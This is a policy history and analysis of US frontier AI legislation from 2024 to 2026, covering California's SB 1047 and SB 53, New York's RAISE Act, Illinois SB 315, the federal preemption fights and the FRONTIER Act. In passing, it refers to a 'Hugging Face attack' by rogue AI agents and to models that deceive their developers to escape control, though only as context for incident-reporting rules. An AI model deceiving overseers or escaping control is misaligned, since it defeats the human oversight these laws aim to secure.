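Meetings became easier to get. Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. That September he had arranged to see one representative in Washington, but others kept joining, and he thought about six members came through. They asked how much time was left and what they should do. Zvi Mowshowitz relays the account in his newsletter, thezvi, along with an observer's report of a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. The observer was surprised by how much senators from both parties already knew about the Hugging Face attack.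 Both accounts come from people who welcomed the change, and nobody has published a count of meeting requests before and after.

The polling is also second-hand, but it separates how worried voters were from how much the issue mattered to them. Most of the figures come from David Shor, a Democratic data analyst whom Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes:

| Finding in autumn 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|
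| 80% of voters thought AI would probably cause widespread job losses within five to ten years | Concern |
| 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | Concern |
| Nearly 80% of Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, in a separate poll | Policy preference |
| AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime | Salience |

Shor said that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked in the lower half of his list, so most voters who were worried about it probably cared more about other issues. A legislator could agree with the 64% and still reasonably expect to lose few votes by doing nothing. News-driven salience may also fade before Congress finishes a bill, and the meetings it brings may dwindle too.

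Existing reputations seem to have influenced whom lawmakers turned to. The Senate witnesses included Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn and Daniel Kokotajlo. Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had co-published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Kokotajlo was already known for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. But senators could have chosen all three for their expertise, without any earlier relationship. The subcommittee's staff could say who suggested each witness, but apparently nobody has asked them publicly.

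The evidence of prior contacts is stronger for Soares. RedState, citing Pirate Wires, reports that DEY had booked interviews for him in advance to coincide with Coxon's publicity. Representative Greg Casar had already taken up the issue after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Soares wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. When the other members of Congress sought answers that Tuesday, Soares was already in the building because one of their colleagues had agreed to see him.

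## From California's vetoed bill to state frontier AI laws, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, but California, New York and Illinois each had a law for frontier developers. These laws began with SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Two of the advocacy groups that sponsored it returned in 2025 with a milder bill, which he signed, and New York and Illinois then borrowed much of its text. The legislatures published the successive drafts, so readers can see which provisions survived.

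### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three organisations sponsored it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that had published the 2023 statement on extinction. A high-school student had founded the second sponsor, Encode, in 2020 to campaign on algorithms. The third, Economic Security California Action, works mostly on economic inequality. It supported the bill's plan for CalCompute, publicly owned computing power that university researchers and startups could use, so the safety groups had a partner with its own reason to want the bill passed.

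The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

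The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

An open letter by current and former employees of frontier AI companies reached California legislators in the official analysis of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened the analysis with a passage from the letter. The letter warned of risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction.

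Wiener made many concessions. The bill went through at least nine amended versions between March and August 2024, according to its official April print and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The March version would have set up a state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The final version had a nine-member board that would mainly approve regulations, with seats for the AI industry and for open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to copy. Those developers had feared having to shut down copies they no longer controlled, and the final text limited the requirement to copies they did control.

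Anthropic had asked legislators to limit enforcement before any harm occurred. The final text let the attorney general seek the largest fines only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the amended bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would turn the companies' existing commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

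The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* reports that he objected to the bill singling out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the bill he signed exactly a year later also relied on the 10²⁶ threshold.

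### How the sponsors got a signature

When Newsom announced the veto, he also said a group of experts would help him develop rules for AI. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The others were Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured openness about companies' safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

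Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around much of this advice. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) states in its opening findings that the governor's group "has recommended sound principles". This effectively let Wiener and the sponsors draw on the credibility of experts Newsom had chosen himself, which made the bill awkward for him to reject.

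The Senate's floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's outside sponsors. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on state AI safety laws, was new to the list, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer on it. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on SB 1047 at the Action Fund, had moved to Encode and brought his knowledge of that bill and his contacts in Sacramento, as Bourdieu would expect of capital that belongs to a person.

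Unlike the vetoed bill, the new one did not ban the release of dangerous models, require developers to be able to shut models down, or require operators of computing clusters to check their customers. Legislators also dropped an audit requirement that was in an earlier draft. Technology trade groups still opposed the bill, but Anthropic endorsed it before the final votes.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to the bill's findings, major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, although not always consistently. Companies had more reason to accept a duty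 similar to their existing practice than one that could stop a release or expose them to large damages.

Despite the concessions, the Senate margin was almost the same as for SB 1047. Senators approved the final bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports.

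CalCompute remained after both rounds of negotiation, but, like the proposed federal clearinghouse, it needs separate funding, and work can begin only if the legislature provides it.

### New York's stronger bill

New York legislators had meanwhile started from a text closer to SB 1047. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Gounardes's March 2025 version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), required annual audits and protected whistleblowers. The bill that the legislature passed in June had neither provision, but it still barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

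Governor Kathy Hochul wanted more changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she proposed scaling the bill back after technology companies lobbied against it, then agreed to sign it if legislators made her changes the following year. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

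The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces most of the original text with California's wording. It drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines by nine-tenths. Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable, because a company could not easily tell in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk. But legislators could have defined the term more precisely, and cutting the fines did not make the duty clearer.

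New York improved on California's law in some ways. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, with power to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Legislators also changed a few of California's words, so that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" matters such as testing and security, rather than how it "approaches" them.

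Who outside the legislature helped write the New York bill is harder to identify, because the printed bill names only legislators as sponsors. The industry's opposition is visible in its campaign spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, later spent more than $8 million against Bores in a congressional primary, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The money went toward an election rather than changing the bill, but other legislators almost certainly noticed it.

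### Sixteen days in Illinois

Illinois legislators often keep placeholder bills that they can fill with new text late in the session. SB 315 was one of these. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first AI amendment to it on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it unanimously on 27 May, 16 days after the amendment was filed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the Republican leaders of both chambers among its many sponsors.

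Legislators could move so fast because they had existing text to work from. The Illinois General Assembly's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, repeated parts of SB 1047's opening findings almost word for word. Another earlier bill, the Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), followed California's SB 53 and gave the final law its name. The enacted *Public Act 104-0538* also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

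Shared wording is weak evidence that an advocacy group carried the text from one state to another. The amendments to the Illinois bill are better evidence of a group's influence. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments responded to concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency by clarifying who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect company secrets. Legislators therefore tried to satisfy a safety group, among others, though the report doesn't show which words the group supplied.

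In February, Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced an alternative, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer only had to publish a safety plan and a transparency report. Cunningham later became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315, whose official summary includes no such protection.

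OpenAI and Anthropic approved of Illinois's SB 315 (Fisher Phillips, *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*), but industry trade groups opposed it (da Costa, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. Congress could still override that standard.

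### The texts compared

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 | Illinois SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Same as SB 53 | Main duties for developers with revenue over $500 million |
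| Safety plan | Published, before training | Published; developer must follow it | Published, before release | Published in detail; developer must follow it | Published, from 2028 |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
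| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Mainly staff who work on serious risks | No provision | No provision | Protected |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
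| Damages sought by the state | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines, which make New York and Illinois look stricter than California. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody is hurt. Under SB 1047 the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 a theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. New York's amended law has a shorter deadline than SB 53 but uses the same definition, so the developer would probably have nothing to report there either.

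The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would raise a similar problem, because a developer could reasonably argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack. Under SB 53, an attack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would count only if the model had deceived its developer to escape control, in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would both have covered a model that acted on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

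The money thresholds also cover different companies. A startup that spent $300 million training a model but had little revenue would have fallen fully under SB 1047. Under SB 53 it has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but does not need a safety framework. The revenue test spares the companies that can least afford compliance staff, but it could also leave out a well-funded laboratory that builds dangerous models before it sells anything.

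The newer laws set much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million. The RAISE Act as passed allowed $10 million, and SB 53 allows $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company that must publish a framework. But SB 1047's fines depended on harm or an imminent threat, while California can now fine a large developer for a late report even if nobody has been hurt. The newer laws also leave existing liability law in place, so victims can still sue.

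Developers now write many of their own obligations. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives useful help with biological weapons, and another promises only to "consider" that risk before a release. If both release such a model, the first has broken its framework and can be fined, while the second may have complied. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. New York's requirement that frameworks be detailed should help if its new office is willing to reject vague ones.

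### How the audit clause came back

SB 1047 required an auditor's report to assess how the developer complied, identify any failures, recommend improvements and examine the company's internal controls. The lead auditor had to sign the report. New York's first draft repeated these requirements almost word for word and gave companies 90 days to comply after they first qualified as large developers.

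New York legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill in June 2025, so it was not lost in Hochul's later negotiations. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech included audits in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. He then became the chief House sponsor of SB 315, which made audits a legal requirement.

The Illinois wording is very close to New York's abandoned draft. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", a phrase that appears in both texts. The duty begins in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. New York's draft used the same formula with a different date. Illinois therefore had access to a nearly finished provision that two other legislatures had dropped. Whittlestone and the Center for AI Policy had hoped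 that prepared text would be useful in this way.

However, the Illinois audit covers less than SB 1047's would have. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with all the developer's safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. If a company sets a lax limit on dangerous abilities and keeps to it, the auditor may have no failure to report.

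Developers hire their own auditors, so the auditors' independence will matter too. The law requires auditors to have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also have access to the unredacted documents they need. But a firm that depends on a few frontier developers for its income would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with them, even without any other financial tie.

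California took up auditing in separate bills. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had reviewed SB 1047, proposed a state register and standards of conduct for AI auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. Both bills dealt with who could check AI systems, but neither originally required frontier developers to hire an auditor, whereas the Illinois law guaranteed demand for audits. The two approaches could work well together, although legal protection for certified models would give developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

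### A withdrawn bill in Utah

A similar bill failed in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed it in 2026 to require AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclosed problems. The Trump administration opposed the bill, and Fiefia withdrew it.

Utah's bill failed even though a member of the governing party sponsored it and it followed a tested legislative model. Illinois Republicans had supported similar duties almost unanimously, but they were in the minority and could vote for a popular bill without taking the main responsibility for it. Utah's Republican majority would have had to pass its bill against the wishes of a Republican president. Safety groups can offer legislators research and drafting, but little that compensates for that kind of political risk.

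According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia plans to bring the bill back. He said Utah legislators were also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said legislators first had to define what an audit would measure. That is a fair demand, which the Illinois law only partly meets.

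### Compromise or surrender?

Supporters of the compromises can argue that a modest law gave legislators and companies time to get used to regulation and made the next step easier. SB 1047 was vetoed despite winning large majorities, but SB 53, which passed by a similar margin, became law and the model for two other states. The sponsors had returned within months of the veto, used the governor's own experts to support their case and kept enough goodwill to negotiate with Anthropic. Audits then came back in less than two years, with the approval of OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047.

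Critics can reply that the groups gave up the provisions that would have mattered most. None of the three states forbids companies to release models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The largest fines are trivial for companies of this size, and the main duties resemble what leading developers were already doing. OpenAI and Anthropic may have approved the Illinois law because they now accept oversight, or just because it will burden them little.

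The critics are right about the content of the laws, but their case that the groups could have got more is weaker. Newsom vetoed the California bill that banned risky releases, and Hochul would sign New York's only if legislators promised to remove the ban. The New York legislature could have broken that promise and refused to amend the law, but the sponsors would then have found it very hard to reach another agreement with her, and she could still have vetoed their later bills.

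Expertise and persistence probably explain why workable text was ready in three states, and why the audit clause did not disappear when New York dropped it. But expertise and persistence gave the groups much less power over governors, who were also hearing from some of the richest companies in the world. A group could have drafted a better definition of unreasonable risk for Hochul, but she would still have needed a political reason to accept the ban.

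## Federal preemption fights and the limits of a blocking coalition, 2025 to 2026

Congress could still override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with many other state AI laws. Technology companies and their allies in Washington pushed for this repeatedly from 2025. AI safety groups helped stop them as part of an unusually broad coalition. The coalition then had much more trouble agreeing on a federal law to support.

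### How the moratorium failed

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The opponents of preemption had different motives. Child-safety advocates wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots, unions wanted protection for workers, and populist conservatives distrusted the large technology companies. AI safety groups wanted to save bills such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then before state legislatures. State officials were defending their own powers, and 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to object.

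Marsha Blackburn was probably the senator who mattered most. She is a Republican from Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Two days before the vote, she agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists. Critics said the exemptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal the next day. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium. The moratorium's supporters gave up, and even Cruz voted for the amendment. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

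The margin therefore exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium on principle. Blackburn's concerns suggest that child-safety advocates and musicians influenced her more than people worried about catastrophic risk did. AI safety groups contributed research, staff and money to the campaign, but there is little public evidence that they changed any senator's vote.

### Preemption without Congress

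Supporters tried again that November, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence authorisation act. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group that had fought the moratorium, called the idea "politically-toxic" in *ALERT* (2025) and said the coalition was already fighting back. Congress left preemption out of the final act.

On 11 December, President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that it told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from the money left in a federal broadband fund for purposes other than building networks. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority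 to eliminate state laws.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission could not preempt state law. These measures were not statutes, and the coalition had good legal arguments against them.

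But the administration could influence states without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason. The frontier bill that Doug Fiefia withdrew in Utah had cleared a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader in February to oppose it. Fiefia then won 69.5% of the vote against a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary. One race proves little, but it suggests that defying the White House on AI was less dangerous than some Utah Republicans may have feared.

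Companies still had a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), cited states that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so. CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure is much less persuasive, since about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue he assumes faster AI adoption would bring.

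### The June draft and the campaign against it

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks like those required in California and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft included outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists incident reporting among its provisions.

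In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people and companies used them. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Roll Call reported that the draft text did not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it.

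The line between developing and using a model would also be hard to draw. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and a company argues that it can comply only by retraining its model. A court would have to decide whether the state was regulating use or development. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

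Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had supported, led the most aggressive campaign. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Based on Roll Call's dates, the advertisements started a few days before she published the draft, so ARI was attacking the expected preemption clause before the public could read what she had obtained in return.

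The House Democratic Commission on AI also opposed the draft within hours. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). This is unfair, because the draft contained substantial safety duties. The criticism makes more sense coming from a child-safety group, which would gain little from audits for biological weapons risk and might lose state laws it had spent years winning.

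Some people concerned mainly with catastrophic risk also thought the trade was bad. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its broad preemption would make it harmful overall unless Congress fixed it.

### Leicht's objection and the case for waiting

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the safety groups made a mistake that goes beyond one draft. In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, he argues that the coalition suited the fight against the moratorium because its members only had to agree on what they opposed. To pass a law, they must agree on what they want and what they would give up for it. Most members would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI, so a safety group that accepted that deal would risk losing its allies.

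He says ARI's advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions. They linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He worries most that other legislators who care about AI safety but disagree with the coalition about privacy, copyright or technology regulation in general may decide that proposing a compromise is not worth the trouble.

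The attack on Trahan also looks strange under Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory. She wanted frontier developers to accept audits and report incidents, so a safety group would normally help her with drafting and research. ARI instead pressured her through her constituents. That could still make sense if she was willing to give way on the point that mattered most to ARI, but it would probably make her less inclined to take the group's advice later.

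Leicht also says the groups believed that waiting would get them better terms in Congress, because state laws would become stronger and public concern would grow. This gave them reason to defeat a premature deal quickly. He considers this reasonable and admits that he liked the draft, which may have made its rejection look worse to him.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely the present deal is to pass. Suppose a safety group values the draft at 40 points and a possible later law at 70. If the group's support would guarantee that the draft passes, waiting is better only if the later law has more than about a 57% chance of passing (40/70). If its support would give the draft only a 10% chance, supporting it is worth 4 points, and a 6% chance of the later law justifies waiting. These numbers are invented and leave out any harm AI does in the meantime. Leicht thought the draft would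 almost certainly have failed anyway, so by this calculation the groups lost little by rejecting it. His argument rests almost entirely on the compromises that other legislators may now never propose.

### The July bill

Trahan, at least, was not deterred, and on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Four other members who had backed the draft, two from each party, joined them (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

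The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. The revenue threshold is much lower than California's, so it would include some well-funded companies that have only begun to sell their products.

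A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. This would address a weakness of the state laws, which let developers write many of their own obligations. The bill also defines a safety incident more broadly than California does, so developers would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model even if nobody had died or been injured.

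Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to report on them at least every six months. This organisation would judge whether a company's framework and other safeguards were good enough, whereas the Illinois auditor only has to check whether a company follows its own framework.

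The standard for "good enough" is less strict than it sounds, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, or ten expected deaths, and its developer expects it to save 100 lives through better medicine, the developer could argue that it passes. Verifiers might reject the estimate, but they would have to dispute predictions that are hard to test.

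If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. None of the three state laws gives an official a comparable power. However, the bill would prevent the president and federal agencies from restricting a model on the same grounds in any other way.

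The preemption clause became narrower but lost its time limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause was aimed at state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep their laws on child safety and government purchasing. They could also apply consumer protection and privacy laws to the use of AI, as long as these imposed no duties on how developers built, tested or released their models.

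| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Third-party audits | Yearly audits, plus reports on the largest developers at least every six months | Adds audits of AI's role in building new AI |
| State laws overridden | Laws regulating the development of AI models | Duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
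| How long | Three years | No limit | Full text not published |

Several former critics changed their minds. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft because its preemption reached too far. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *ICYMI*, the group then worked with the sponsors and endorsed the July bill. In the office's collection of reactions, *What They're Saying*, Encode's Nathan Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, and Leicht thought it worth trying to pass. Trahan's office chose favourable quotations, but several of these people still wanted changes.

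ARI welcomed the improvements but did not endorse the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that preemption would begin at once while the market for private verification would take years to develop. If the president had signed the bill on 1 January 2027, for example, large developers would have had until at least January 2028 to publish federal safety frameworks, but California could have lost the power to enforce its own requirement immediately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, raised the same problem. ARI also pointed out that the bill had no channel for whistleblowers and let developers make the initial decision about whether to release a dangerous model.

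The changes in July are good evidence for the coalition's view that a better deal was available. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, too soon for that news to explain seven weeks of revisions. It is harder to say which critics deserve the credit. ARI's advertisements may have shown Trahan that broad preemption would hurt her in her district, while groups such as Public Knowledge helped her find wording they could accept. Trahan publicly credits Public Knowledge's detailed criticism, but she has little reason to praise advertisements that attacked her.

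### Trahan's November rewrite

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changed the preemption clause to set a federal minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose how far AI systems were building new models with little human involvement and accept audits of that work.

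Comparing state and federal laws under a federal floor would not always be simple. New York's law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but does not cover thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. If the federal law covered every theft but gave developers ten days to report it, New York's law would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer thefts, and a court might have to decide whether New York's rule survived.

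The rewrite gave ARI what it had demanded in June, less than six months after the groups rejected the draft. The coalition had bet that conditions would improve, and they did, partly through luck, since the groups did not cause most of what happened in between. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic increased concern about AI, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

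The better terms may also be harder to pass. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Preemption was the main thing industry and many Republicans stood to gain from the original trade. A floor gives them much less of it, because companies would still have to follow stricter rules in states that wanted them.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and, with Democrats holding at least 259 House seats, up to 31 House Republicans. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. A weaker bill that Trump would sign could therefore do more than one that every group in the coalition likes.

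The evidence only partly supports Leicht's warning about deterrence. Trahan kept revising her bill, and H.R. 9925 grew from five cosponsors to 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The same article lists many rival proposals, so legislators were evidently not afraid to write AI bills. But few Democrats now seem interested in trading away state laws. Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, said he would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats may have learned to fear that compromise, or they may see no need for it after winning the election.

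### The new Congress

In November House members from both parties started the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It had more than two dozen members by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that the members plan to help write bills and to investigate AI failures quickly, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus cannot approve legislation, but it gives safety groups a list of sympathetic offices in both parties and a reason to offer them help before the next incident.

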